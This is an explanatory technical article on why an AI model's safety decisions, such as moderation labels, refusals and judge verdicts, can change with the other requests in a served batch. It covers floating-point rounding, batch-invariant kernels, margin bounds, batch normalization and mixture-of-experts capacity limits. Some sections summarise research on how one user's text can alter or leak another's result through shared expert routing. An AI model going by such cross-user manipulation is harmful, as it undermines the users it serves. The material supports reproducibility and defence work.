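# When a Safety Decision Depends on Other Requests in the Batch

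## Batched serving and the independence of requests

Batched inference runs many users' requests through an AI model together, in one pass, to use the hardware efficiently. Large language models are ordinarily served this way, including in systems that make safety decisions, such as whether a comment counts as abusive or whether a chatbot should answer a dangerous question. The other requests in the batch can affect these decisions, although people who rely on such a decision generally assume that it depends only on the request it concerns. The number of other requests can change how the hardware rounds its arithmetic, and in some designs their text also enters the calculation. The effect is usually too small to matter, but it can change a decision that is close to a threshold.

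### One request on a busy server

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. Each new token takes a forward pass, a single run of calculation through all the model's layers. For every pass, the accelerator, typically a GPU, has to load the model's weights (its learned numbers) from memory. With one user, each load yields one token, but a batch of ten users can share a load and get one token each. Gordic explains in *Inside vLLM*, a walkthrough of a popular open-source serving program, that below a certain batch size the loading takes up most of the time, so computing ten tokens can take about as long as computing one. Above that size, the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and each additional request slows the next token for every user in the batch.

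In early batching, the server took a fixed group of requests and waited for the slowest to finish before starting the next group, which left the GPU partly idle, according to Hugging Face's *Continuous batching architecture*. Continuous batching lets requests join and leave at every generation step. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) traces the method to Orca, a serving system that Yu and colleagues presented in 2022. *Beyond Binary Priorities* (2026) describes continuous batching as standard in all modern serving systems.

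Suppose a user sends a chatbot a question near the edge of what it will answer. In the August 2025 version of vLLM that Gordic describes, the server turns the text into tokens and sends it to the queue of the engine copy with the lightest load, calculated as four times the number of waiting requests plus the number of running ones. At every step, a scheduler first serves the requests that are already generating, then admits waiting ones while the step's token budget and the cache memory allow. If a long prompt exceeds the remaining budget, the scheduler processes as much as fits and holds the rest for a later step, so how the server splits a prompt can depend on how busy it is.

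Once the scheduler has admitted the question, the engine joins all the requests in the step into one long sequence. Masks stop each request from attending to any tokens but its own, so the model does not use other users' text as context for the question. For each request, the forward pass produces a score, called a logit, for every token the model could write next. A sampler uses these scores to pick a token. The server appends it and runs another pass if the answer is not complete. An answer of 300 tokens takes about 300 passes, and the batch can change between any two of them.

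### Where the safety decision comes from

A moderation classifier reads a text, often in a single forward pass, and returns a score for each of a few classes, such as "abusive" and "acceptable". The operator either takes the highest-scoring class as the label or sets a threshold and acts on any score above it. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) lists content moderation among the uses of such classifiers and notes that operators commonly monitor them through aggregate figures such as accuracy. Those figures can stay the same while individual labels change, if the newly correct labels offset the newly wrong ones.

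A chatbot refuses through the text it writes rather than through a single score, and a person or a program then reads the reply and labels it as a refusal or as compliance. Each token affects all the later ones, so a small early change in the token scores can change the rest of the answer. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) measures refusal by running the same prompt under two or more serving conditions and comparing the labels.

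A judge model's verdict is another kind of safety decision. The judge is a language model that reads an item, such as a social-media comment or another model's reply, and writes a rating. Kadadekar used one to score replies in an experiment on batch composition, and showed it only the prompt and reply under study so that it had no information about the rest of the batch. This is a sensible precaution, but it controls only the judge's input. A judge is also a served model, so its own requests may share batches with others.

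In all of these cases a flip is a change in the final decision on the same input when only the serving condition changes.

### Batch independence, shape and content

Let *x* be a request, *s* the shape of the batch that carries it, and *c* the content of that batch. The shape is the number of requests and the padded or total length of their tokens. The content is what the co-batched requests say. Write the result for *x* as *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*). Batch independence holds if

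*f*(*x*; *s*, *c*) = *f*(*x*; *s*′, *c*′)

for every pair of batches that could carry *x*. In words, *f* is constant in its last two arguments. The result can mean the raw scores or the decision that follows from them, and independence of the scores is the stricter demand. A label survives a small movement in the scores if its margin, the gap between the two leading options or between a score and its threshold, is wide enough.

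A request's result can depend on the number and lengths of the other messages in its batch (the batch's shape) without depending on what those messages say (their content). If there are seven other messages, for example, replacing them with any seven of the same lengths would then leave the result unchanged. Shape dependence and content dependence both break batch independence, but they have different causes and need different fixes. They also differ in what another user could do on purpose, since anyone can add load to a server, but the wording of a message can affect a stranger's result only if there is content dependence.

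An experiment can separate the effect of a batch's shape from the effect of its text by holding the shape fixed and replacing only the text. Adding a request changes both, and swapping one neighbour for another usually changes the length. Kasa and colleagues keep the padded width constant while they change which texts share the batch. In a separate experiment, they let the lengths of random neighbours alter the width, and they report this as a joint change of both factors. Kadadekar also studies batch size and batch composition separately, and observes that a server that queues requests one after another can show the first kind of variation even when users' requests don't actually overlap.

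The shape of a batch also depends on padding. Serving engines often record a sequence of GPU operations once for a given size and replay it, padding smaller batches to fit. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for reproducible serving, gives the example of a step with 31 tokens that runs as 32, with one dummy token added. Steps with 31 and 32 tokens therefore run at the same shape, but a slightly larger batch might run at a different one.

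Security researchers have their own names for independence. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, call it batch isolation or non-interference, and require that each user's output depend solely on that user's own input, whatever the others submit. Their threat model leaves the shapes of the inputs and outputs unprotected, on the assumption that these carry no secrets. What they set out to prove is therefore mostly the content half of the definition above:

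*f*(*x*; *s*, *c*) = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*′).

This test is reasonable if the concern is one customer stealing another's data. But a model can pass it and still give results that change with batch size, so passing does not show that the same input will get the same moderation label at noon and at midnight.

Zhao and colleagues ask for more. They define the property for a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation such as a matrix multiplication. Let *F*ₙ be the kernel on a batch *X* of *n* requests, and *F*ₘ the same kernel on another batch *X*′ of *m* requests. The kernel is batch-invariant if, whenever request *i* of the first batch is identical to request *j* of the second,

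*F*ₙ(*X*)ᵢ = *F*ₘ(*X*′)ⱼ

for all *n*, *m*, *i* and *j*. This covers shape and content, and also the slot that a request occupies. They distinguish it from position invariance, under which a request may move to another slot without any change in its result, provided that the shape stays the same. Most of the standard kernels they examined are position-invariant and not batch-invariant.

### Determinism, invariance and sampling

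A system is run-to-run deterministic if running the same batch on it again gives the same bits. It is batch-invariant if a request gives the same bits whatever batch it is in. People often use "deterministic" for either property, so engineers can correctly call a server deterministic even though a user who repeats a request may get a different output because the other requests in the batch have changed.

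In a toy example, a classifier adds four numbers to get a comment's abuse score and flags scores of 101 or more. The hardware keeps three significant digits after each addition. One user's comment produces the numbers 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. A single request doesn't provide enough work to fill the GPU's processors, so the kernel splits the sum between two of them. With four requests, each processor can compute whole sums, adding the numbers from left to right. The numbers are invented, but the two orders of addition follow an illustration by Zhao and colleagues.

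| Load | Order of addition | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The comment alone | (100 + 0.4) + (0.4 + 0.4) | 100 + 0.8, rounded to 101 | flagged |
| The comment with three others | ((100 + 0.4) + 0.4) + 0.4 | 100 at every stage | not flagged |

An engineer who reruns the lone request a thousand times gets 101 every time, and one who reruns the batch of four always gets 100, so neither sees any randomness. A user, who cannot see the server's load, submits the same comment at night and again at midday and gets two different decisions. The content of the other three comments doesn't affect the result, so this is dependence on shape. The decision changes only because the threshold separates 100 from 101. The server would flag a comment with a score of 140 at any hour.

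Two short programs in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* show the same behavior on real hardware. One multiplies the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times and gets identical results each time. The other multiplies a single row by a matrix, then multiplies again with that row as the first of 2,048, and compares the two results for that row. They differ by as much as 1,669, whereas in exact arithmetic they would be equal. The difference is this large mainly because the entries run from −1,000 to 1,000, so single products can reach a million. For complete models, Kasa and colleagues found that repeating an identical serving context reproduced a classifier's scores bit for bit on every hardware and software configuration they tried.

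Thinking Machines Lab concludes that varying load is the main reason nearly all language-model services give inconsistent answers. The server gives the same output whenever it receives the same full set of requests, but a single user can't control what everyone else sends. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which introduces a deterministic mode for another open-source serving program, repeats this explanation.

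Sampling is a separate source of variation. A chatbot normally draws its next token at random, favoring those with better scores, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favors them. At temperature 0 the model always takes the top-scoring token, but its answers can still change because the scores can shift with the batch, as Kadadekar warns in connection with refusal tests run at that setting. Random sampling can also be made repeatable. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* gives an example that uses a temperature of 0.7 with a fixed seed, the number that starts the random generator, and is meant to produce the same output at any batch size. This requires tying the random numbers to the request. If they were tied to slots in the batch, Zhao and colleagues point out, a request that moved to another slot would get a different draw from identical scores.

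vLLM's *Reproducibility* describes similar options. By default, vLLM does not guarantee repeatable results, because doing so would make it slower. Someone running a fixed set of prompts offline can either make the scheduling deterministic, so that the same batches form each time, or turn on batch invariance. The operator of a live server can only use batch invariance, because they can't control when requests arrive. Both options guarantee repeatable results only on the same hardware and vLLM version.

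### Items that share a prompt

"Batching" also has a second meaning. To save money, an operator may paste 25 comments into a single prompt and ask a judge model for 25 verdicts. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, call this in-context batching. No mask separates the comments, so the verdict on the twelfth can be affected by the other 24 comments and by the eleven verdicts already given. They call the missing property separability, which means that the verdict on an item should not depend on which items accompany it, their order, or its position among them. Verdicts often do depend on these things. In five small models, a new random grouping changed 11–22% of decisions on harm and on the grading of short answers.

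In the notation above, the whole prompt with its 25 comments is *x*. A server could satisfy batch independence, returning the same 25 verdicts under any load, and the verdict on comment twelve would still depend on the other comments in the prompt. Batch-invariant kernels do not remove that dependence, and Xie and Alanwar recommend giving each ambiguous item its own prompt. The two effects can also occur together, since a prompt full of comments is one request among many on a busy server. Xie and Alanwar therefore treat the server's numerical noise as a separate factor and measure it by rerunning the same prompts one at a time.

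## How the size of a batch changes rounding and can flip a decision

Rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added, as in the toy abuse classifier with three decimal digits. Many real models run in bf16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the mantissa, which holds the significant digits. The format also assumes a leading 1 that it doesn't store, which gives eight binary digits of precision. Every whole number up to 256 fits exactly, but between 256 and 512 only the even ones do.

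Take the sum of 256, 1 and 1. The exact value of 256 + 1 is 257, halfway between two numbers that bf16 can hold, 256 and 258. The standard rule for ties picks the one whose last binary digit is 0, which here is 256. The second 1 then disappears in the same way. If the two 1s come first, they make 2, which is large enough to survive:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Matrix multiplication kernels commonly limit such errors by keeping the running total in fp32, a 32-bit format with 24 binary digits of precision, where the same loss first occurs at 16,777,216. But if the kernel then stores the finished total in bf16, this last rounding can widen a tiny difference. For example, 256.9999 becomes 256, and 257.0001 becomes 258.

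A short program from Thinking Machines Lab adds eight numbers (1, 0.01, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻¹⁰ and their negatives) in 10,000 random orders. The exact total is zero, but the program returned 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero. A language model adds far longer lists of numbers, many times in every layer.

### How load sets the order of addition

A kernel is fast when it keeps all of the GPU's cores busy, so the toy example's kernel split the comment's sum when the comment ran alone. Real GPUs have many more cores than the one in the example. Those used in *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) have 114 each. Operations that treat each number separately have no sum to split. In a language model, the long sums occur in normalization, matrix multiplication and attention.

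Normalization rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, using the average of their squares. If there are at least as many tokens as cores, each core processes complete lists, and a larger batch only gives it more of them. The squares within each list are still added in the same order. That order changes when the batch is small enough for the kernel to split a list across cores.

A matrix multiplication kernel cuts the output into rectangular tiles and assigns them to cores. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a 1,024 by 1,024 output is cut into 64 tiles of 128 by 128, which would leave 50 of 114 cores idle. A method called Split-K then divides each sum, whose length is K, between cores. The batch affects this because one side of the output is the total number of tokens in the batch, which depends on both the number of other requests and the lengths of their prompts.

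Batch size also affects the choice of tile size. The GPU's matrix hardware processes a whole tile with one instruction, and instructions for different tile sizes may add in different orders internally. An instruction built for 256 rows wastes most of its work on a batch of 32, so a kernel library may switch to a smaller one. At a batch size of one, the fastest kernels usually don't use the matrix hardware. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, notes that cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard matrix library, cannot provide batch invariance, and DeepSeek replaced it throughout.

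Gond and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both list standard matrix multiplication as position-invariant, meaning that a row's result doesn't depend on its place in the batch. But Kasa and colleagues found that moving a text to another row of the same batch shifted a classifier's scores by about 0.00001 on their GPU, without changing any label. They attribute this to the row's place within the tiles. At least one method, stream-K, splits the sums differently for different tiles, so position invariance seems to depend on which kernel the library selects.

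Attention compares a new token with the earlier tokens of the same request and computes a weighted sum of their stored values. While a model is writing, each request contributes one new token per step, so a few long conversations may leave some cores idle. Split-KV addresses this by dividing a conversation's history into pieces that separate cores can process. If a history of 1,000 tokens is split into four pieces, each core adds up 250 values, and changing the number of pieces changes how the values are grouped. The scheduling method in FlashInfer, a library of attention kernels, uses the largest piece size that still fills all the cores, so the grouping depends on which other requests are running.

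Splitting a long prompt across scheduling steps can have the same effect. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens and handles stored and new tokens separately. A 128-token prompt processed all at once takes four blocks. If a busy server processes 80 tokens first and the other 48 later, then at the second step the stored tokens take three blocks and the new ones take two. The kernel adds up five partial results instead of four, even though the text is the same.

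Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, found that one long conversation can change the arithmetic for a short message in the same batch. In both vLLM and SGLang, the attention kernel FlashAttention-3 uses a length limit taken from the whole batch to decide whether it needs a certain mask, and this decision also changes the tiling. The researchers traced some of the differences they measured in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to this decision.

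They also measured how often changing the batch altered a model's scores. They ran the same prompts alone and in batches of two, four and eight, in different orders, and compared every bit of the scores for the next token. Under vLLM's default settings, the scores matched in 177 of 296 comparisons for Llama 3.1 8B and 70 of 296 for Gemma 3 4B. These are not rates for ordinary traffic, because the prompts were random tokens with lengths chosen near the points where kernels tend to change their behaviour. However, the results show that altered bits are routine on a default server. Most of these changes are far too small to change the chosen token.

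### Why thread timing is not the cause

In its September 2025 analysis, Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that language-model services give inconsistent answers because GPU cores run concurrently and finish in an unpredictable order. It accepts that this timing affects some kernels, in which each core adds its partial total to a shared sum as soon as it finishes, through an operation called an atomic add. The order of addition can then change from run to run, even on identical inputs.

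A language model's forward pass normally contains no atomic adds. Large batches provide enough separate sums to keep the cores busy without them. For small batches, kernel writers can split a sum into pieces and combine the pieces in a fixed order, with little loss of speed. Among the operations common in language models, only the backward pass of FlashAttention slows down much without atomic adds, and it runs in training, not when a model answers users. *DeepSeek-V4* similarly reports that run-to-run differences in training typically come from the order of accumulation, often through atomic adds, and mainly in the backward pass.

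In the repeated runs described earlier, an identical batch gave the same bits each time, which also contradicts the timing explanation. Kernels on any processor can adapt to the load, so Thinking Machines Lab expects the same inconsistency from services that run on CPUs or Google's TPU chips.

To see the effect in complete answers, the lab gave Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open model from Alibaba, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's birth date and the word "in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Those eight account for at most eight of the distinct texts, so the other 992 must have later split into at least 72.

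When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, which make serving slower, all 1,000 texts were identical. This comparison traces the splits to the kernels, but it covers one prompt and one model, so it doesn't measure how common such splits are. The comparison alone doesn't rule out thread timing, because the replacement kernels add in a fixed order regardless of timing. The evidence against timing comes from the repeated runs of a fixed batch.

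### When a changed score can change a label

A rounding difference in one layer becomes part of the next layer's input. Kasa and colleagues give a bound for the total. Suppose that layer ℓ, given the same input in two serving conditions, produces outputs that differ by at most ε_ℓ, and that it magnifies any difference already in its input by a factor of at most K_ℓ. If the request starts out identical in both conditions, then after L layers

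final difference ≤ Σ_ℓ ε_ℓ · K_{ℓ+1} · … · K_L

If each of three layers adds a difference of 0.001 and doubles any difference that reaches it, the bound is 0.004 + 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.007. Layers can also shrink differences, and differences can cancel, so a deeper model isn't necessarily less stable.

For a classifier, Kasa and colleagues derive a condition under which the final difference cannot change the label. Let p_y be the probability of class y in a reference condition, such as the request running alone, and let q_y be its probability in another batch. The total variation between the two is half the sum of the absolute changes:

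TV = ½ Σ_y |p_y − q_y|

Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so whatever some classes lose, others gain. The total loss and the total gain both equal TV, which means that no single class can lose or gain more than TV. Let w be the winning class in the reference condition and m its margin over the runner-up. In the other batch, the winner keeps at least p_w − TV, and a rival j reaches at most p_j + TV. Therefore

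q_w − q_j ≥ (p_w − TV) − (p_j + TV) ≥ m − 2 TV

If the margin m is greater than 2 TV, the top label stays ahead of every other label, so the decision cannot change.

Suppose a moderation classifier runs on a comment alone and gives "abusive" 0.52, "acceptable" 0.45 and "spam" 0.03. The margin is 0.07. Here are three invented results for the same comment in busier batches:

| Condition | Abusive | Acceptable | Spam | 2 TV | Label |
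|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.03 | – | abusive |
| Batch A | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.04 | abusive |
| Batch B | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.08 | acceptable |
| Batch C | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.08 | abusive |

In batch A, the label cannot change because the margin of 0.07 is greater than 2 TV, which is 0.04. The probabilities move twice as far in batches B and C, so 2 TV rises to 0.08, and a flip becomes possible but not certain. The label flips in B because the top label loses probability to the runner-up, but it stays the same in C, where the top label loses the same amount to "spam".

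The guarantee covers only the top label. If the operator removes every comment that scores at least 0.50 for abuse, batch C changes the outcome even though "abusive" is still the top label. A single class's score can move by at most TV, so a decision based on a threshold is guaranteed to stay the same only if the score is more than TV away from the threshold. Here the score is only 0.02 away, and TV is 0.04.

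An operator also can't calculate TV without running the comment under both serving conditions. To use the condition in advance, they need a reliable upper limit on how far a change in serving conditions can move the probabilities. In tests by Kasa and colleagues, changing the batch size alone flipped labels only at reduced precision, and mostly at small margins.

The same argument works for raw scores. If no class's score moves by more than ε, the label can't change when the gap between the top two scores is more than 2ε. Some classifiers score a class by adding up a term for every token of the text. If each term can move by up to ε, the gap can move by up to 2Lε for a text of L tokens. With ε = 0.001 and a comment of 200 tokens, the gap can move by up to 0.4 instead of 0.002, though the actual movement may be much smaller.

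### Why a small change spreads through generated text

A single-pass classifier picks its top class and stops, but a chatbot uses each token it picks to calculate the next. At temperature 0, the margin condition therefore applies separately at each step. As long as two runs have written the same text, they pick the same next token if the gap between the top two tokens' scores is more than twice the largest change in any score. Once they pick different tokens, they are working from different texts and can keep diverging without any further rounding differences.

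A long answer also has more opportunities to change than a single classification. If each token had a hypothetical 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping, independently of the rest, a 300-token answer would have about a 26% chance of at least one flip, compared with 0.1% for a single classification with the same chance. Real chances vary a great deal from token to token.

Gond and colleagues measured this pattern with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They ran 350 requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, one at a time to get reference answers of 512 tokens each. Then they sent the same requests to a server at six per second, and the server batched them as they arrived. In the 80 answers they plot, the first few hundred tokens commonly matched the reference, and some answers matched to the end. But after the first mismatch, most had almost no run of matching tokens before the next one.

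Kasa and colleagues compared batch sizes of 1 and 32 on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, using three prompts. In bf16, the texts split after 14 steps for the prompt with the smallest initial margin, 4 for the middle one and 9 for the largest, so a wider margin did not delay the split. By the end, between 91 and 119 of the 128 tokens differed. In fp32, none of the texts split. Three prompts are too few to estimate a rate, but the contrast fits the explanation that higher precision kept the differences too small to change the top token at any step.

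A count of changed texts overstates the number of changed safety decisions. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are different tokens with nearly the same meaning, and two refusals can use different words. The decision flips only when a difference in tokens leads one run to refuse and the other to comply, and experiments on refusal have to measure those cases separately.

### Experts with different workloads

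The Qwen model that wrote the 80 texts is a mixture of experts, like many of the largest language models. In this design, many layers each contain a set of sub-networks called experts, and a router sends every token to the few that score highest for it. *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* (2026) explains that the router handles each token in a shared batch independently, and that some experts may receive many tokens while others receive few.

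Some systems limit how many tokens an expert may take, so one request can directly affect another. Without a limit, every token reaches its chosen experts, but the other requests in the batch still determine how many other tokens those experts process. According to *Cross-Platform Fused MoE Dispatch in Triton* (2026), an expert that receives *n* tokens multiplies a matrix of *n* rows by its weights. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes the same arrangement in a training system with no fixed capacity, where all the experts in a layer have weights of the same shape and routing changes only the number of rows.

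A kernel's tiles and splits can depend on the number of rows, so other requests in the batch can affect how an expert rounds its result for a user's token. This can happen even if the batch keeps the same shape. Two batches may have the same number of requests, with the same lengths, but different words may send three tokens to an expert in one batch and sixty in the other. Because the other requests' numbers never enter the user's sum, their text can affect it only through the number of rows the expert processes, which may change the order of addition.

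How much the workload affects rounding depends on the serving software. *RaMP* (2026), which is about speed and not rounding, compares two GPUs that each hold 16 experts and receive 128 tokens. On the first, every expert gets eight tokens, so tiles of eight rows fit exactly. On the second, four experts get 30 tokens each and eight others get one each, so tiles of 32 rows suit the busy experts better. If a server always chose the fastest tile size, routing could influence the arithmetic. But in one recorded batch, where the fastest sizes ranged from 6 to 32 rows, vLLM's tuning gave every GPU tiles of 24 rows. A fixed tile size like this removes one way for the workload to affect rounding.

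Rounding can also change which experts a token is routed to. If two experts are nearly tied for the last place among those selected, a tiny change in their scores can switch which one gets the token. The two experts have different weights, so the resulting change in output can be much larger than the rounding difference.

None of these four works measured rounding, so the link from expert workload to changed scores is an inference from how kernels generally behave. A small test by Zhao and colleagues suggests that the effect is not universal. They ran 32 prompts on each of two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V3, first alone and then in a batch of 32. Their system processed each prompt separately and padded every later step to the same fixed size. All the tokens and their recorded log probabilities matched, even though real requests had replaced the padding. The answers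 were at most eight tokens long and came from one software setup, so other kernels could still behave differently.

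## How the content of other requests can enter a result

Some designs use numbers from the whole batch in the calculation, or let the other requests determine which parts of the model process a token. Unlike rounding effects, this dependence would remain even in exact arithmetic, and it can change a result by far more than a rounding error.

### Batch normalization

Batch normalization is a layer used mostly in image-recognition networks. It rescales the values in each channel, which is one of the features that the network computes at every point of an image. For a value *z* in one channel, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, give the formula

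z′ = γ · (z − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ is a mean, σ² is a variance, γ and β are numbers learned in training, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the traditional version, the network computes moving averages of the mean and variance during training and uses those same values for every later request, so z′ depends on z alone. If the network instead calculates the mean and variance from the live batch, every request in the batch affects every result.

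Suppose four requests each have one value in a channel, and the user's value is 2. Assume γ is 1, β is 0, and ε is small enough to ignore. The stored mean is 1 and the stored variance is 0.5.

| Other three values | Live mean | Live variance | The 2 with live statistics | The 2 with stored statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 3 | 8.5 | −0.34 | 1.41 |
| 1,000, 1, 1 | 251 | about 187,000 | −0.58 | 1.41 |

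The 2 is above average in one batch and below average in the others, so its normalized value changes sign. Many networks follow this layer with an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, which would set the user's value to zero in the batches where it is below average.

Park and colleagues prove that a single value can move the mean without limit. If *m* of *n* values each exceed the average of the rest by *L*, the overall mean is *mL*/*n* above that average. The variance also grows, so the normalized 2 settles near −0.58 instead of falling without limit. The two 1s settle at almost the same number, so the network can barely distinguish them from the 2. In a real network, each image contributes many values to a channel, so one extreme pixel has much less weight than in this example.

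Operators use live statistics deliberately in test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained model to the data it receives in service. If a network trained on clear photographs receives foggy ones, for example, the fog shifts the averages inside the network, and statistics from the current batch can correct for the shift. Most adaptation methods do this when the network has batch-normalization layers, according to Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. A method called TENT also changes some of the model's parameters, θ, before it makes its predictions:

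θ′ = θ − η · ∂L(batch)/∂θ

L measures how uncertain the predictions are across the batch, and η is the size of the step. Every request contributes to L, so each one affects the parameters that produce everyone's predictions. The next batch starts from the changed parameters, so a request can also affect the predictions for later requests. Some methods adapt to one image at a time, which keeps the predictions independent, but Wu and colleagues note that these methods usually perform worse.

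The same dependence can arise by mistake. In frameworks such as PyTorch, batch normalization uses statistics from the current batch in training mode and stored statistics in evaluation mode. If a developer forgets to switch to evaluation mode before deployment, each request's result will depend on the other requests in its batch. Language models usually avoid this problem because they normalize each token using only that token's values.

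### Experts with a limited number of places

A mixture-of-experts layer can link requests if it limits how many tokens each expert may process. Such limits exist because hardware works most efficiently with equal loads of a known size, but routing generally produces uneven ones. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give the limit as

B_e = round(*kCBT*/*n*)

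for a batch of *B* requests with *T* tokens each, in a layer that has *n* experts and sends each token to *k* of them. The average expert receives *kBT*/*n* tokens, and *C* sets how much room there is above or below that average. With eight requests of 12 tokens, and two of eight experts per token, the average is 24. Setting *C* to 1.6 raises the limit to 38.

Under first-come routing, the layer goes through the tokens in batch order and assigns each one to its highest-scoring expert. If *k* is 2, it then goes through them again to assign second choices. Once an expert is full, the layer ignores further assignments to it.

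Hayes and colleagues illustrate this with two requests of two tokens each and two experts with two places each. All four tokens have expert 1 as their top choice. The request that comes first in the batch fills expert 1, leaving no places there for the other request's tokens. The table follows one request, whose tokens both have expert 1 as their top choice, through this batch and three variations on it, with *k* and *C* set to 1.

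| Batch | Places per expert | Tokens of this request that reach expert 1 |
|---|---|---|
| It comes second, after a request whose tokens go to expert 1 | 2 | 0 |
| It comes second, after a request whose tokens go to expert 2 | 2 | 2 |
| It comes first, before a request whose tokens go to expert 1 | 2 | 2 |
| It runs alone | 1 | 1 |

The top two rows have the same shape and differ only in the other user's text, so the result depends on the content of that text. It also depends on the request's position. Running the request alone doesn't give a neutral reference, because the limit shrinks with the batch, leaving only a single place for the request's own tokens.

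Being first in the batch only partly protects a token when each token goes to two experts. The layer assigns all tokens' first choices before any second choices. If the later request's first choices fill expert 2, a token at the front of the batch can still lose expert 2 as its second choice.

A "dropped" token stays in the text, but it misses the work of the expert that had no room. In most models, a layer adds the experts' outputs to the token's existing representation, *x*:

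y = x + g₁e₁(x) + g₂e₂(x)

The *g* terms are the router's weights and the *e* terms are the experts' outputs. Suppose *x* is 1 and the two experts add 0.5 and 0.25. The result is normally 1.75, but it is 1.25 if the first expert has no room and 1 if neither expert has room. The altered token passes to the next layer, where later tokens of the same request attend to it, so the change can spread through the rest of the answer.

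Removing the limit prevents all drops. Setting it to the number of tokens in the batch does too, because each token can use a given expert only once.

### Expert-choice routing

In expert-choice routing, each expert takes the tokens with the highest scores for it. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, set the number of tokens per expert at

K = *BLγ*/*N*

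where *L* is the number of tokens per request, *N* is the number of experts, and γ is the average number of experts per token. Every expert gets exactly *K* tokens, so the load is always balanced. A token may get several experts or none at all.

In a batch of two requests with two tokens each, two experts and γ = 1, each expert takes two tokens. The user's tokens score 0.7 and 0.6 for expert 1, and 0.3 and 0.4 for expert 2. If the other request's tokens score 0.4 and 0.3 for expert 1, expert 1 takes both of the user's tokens. If the other request contains a different text whose tokens score 0.9 and 0.8 for expert 1, expert 1 takes those. Expert 2 then takes the user's tokens, because the other tokens score only 0.1 and 0.2 for expert 2. The user's text and the batch's shape are the same in both cases, but a different expert processes the user's tokens. Batch order makes no difference here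 unless two scores are tied.

One user's result can depend on other users' requests when each expert selects tokens from the whole batch, as in the setup that Yona and colleagues study. If each expert selected tokens separately within each request, tokens from different users would not compete.

*Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that fill in many words at once instead of writing from left to right. Partway through training, 2.7% of tokens in the average layer got no routed expert when *K* was fixed, and 8.0% when it varied between steps. In the first layer, the share was 20–32%. These tokens still passed through a shared expert, which processes every token, so they missed only part of the layer's computation.

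### Which systems drop tokens when they serve users

Published evidence suggests that large language models usually keep every assignment when they serve users. Dropping is mainly a training technique. *CIPHER-MoE* (2026), which covers the training of trillion-parameter models, finds that dropping excess assignments gives better results than sending them to other experts that have room. A model trained this way can still be served without a limit.

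Mixtral-8x7B, a widely used open model, has no expert limit in its default implementation, so Hayes and colleagues had to add one to demonstrate an attack. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the model drops no tokens in training or when answering users. During training, the developers balance the load across experts by adding a bias to each expert's score when the router ranks them. After each step, they lower the bias if the expert had too many tokens in that batch and raise it if it had too few. When the model is answering users, they balance the load in other ways, such as running extra copies of the busiest experts.

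DeepSeek-V4 keeps V3's expert design and follows V3's settings unless its report specifies otherwise. First-come dropping would also defeat the batch invariance that its developers aim for, so V4 very probably drops no tokens either. In V4's earliest layers, a fixed rule assigns experts by the token's ID number, so even the rest of the user's own text doesn't affect the choice. *DeepSeek-V4* calls this hash routing.

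General serving software appears to work the same way. *Efficient CPU-GPU collaborative MoE inference via Adaptive Expert Assignment* describes a batch of *N* tokens under continuous batching as producing *N* × *K* token-expert pairs, where *K* is the number of experts per token. This is the full number of pairs, with none dropped to meet a limit. In *RankLane*, a paper on chips that need fixed workloads, Ni, Yu and colleagues (2026) say that vLLM adds up the outputs of all of a token's selected experts. They also cite MegaBlocks, a set of GPU kernels that handles uneven expert loads without dropping tokens.

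Some accelerators make this harder because their software fixes the size of every operation before the router runs. Ni and colleagues worked with one such chip, Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100, and the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, which sends each token to 8 of 128 experts. In one layer, one expert received 127 tokens from a 128-token piece of a prompt. Reserving room for all *T* tokens at every expert would prevent overflow, but it would take 128*T* rows for 8*T* assignments, 16 times as many as the model uses.

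RankLane sorts the experts by their current load and gives the largest slots to the busiest ones. If an expert still receives too many tokens for its slot, the system runs that piece of the prompt again with full capacity. A system can therefore have fixed limits without dropping tokens. *Efficient Mixture-of-Experts LLM Inference with Apple Silicon NPUs* (2026) describes another system with fixed capacities and attributes none of its efficiency to dropping tokens, though the system may still drop some.

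### Adding a limit to save time

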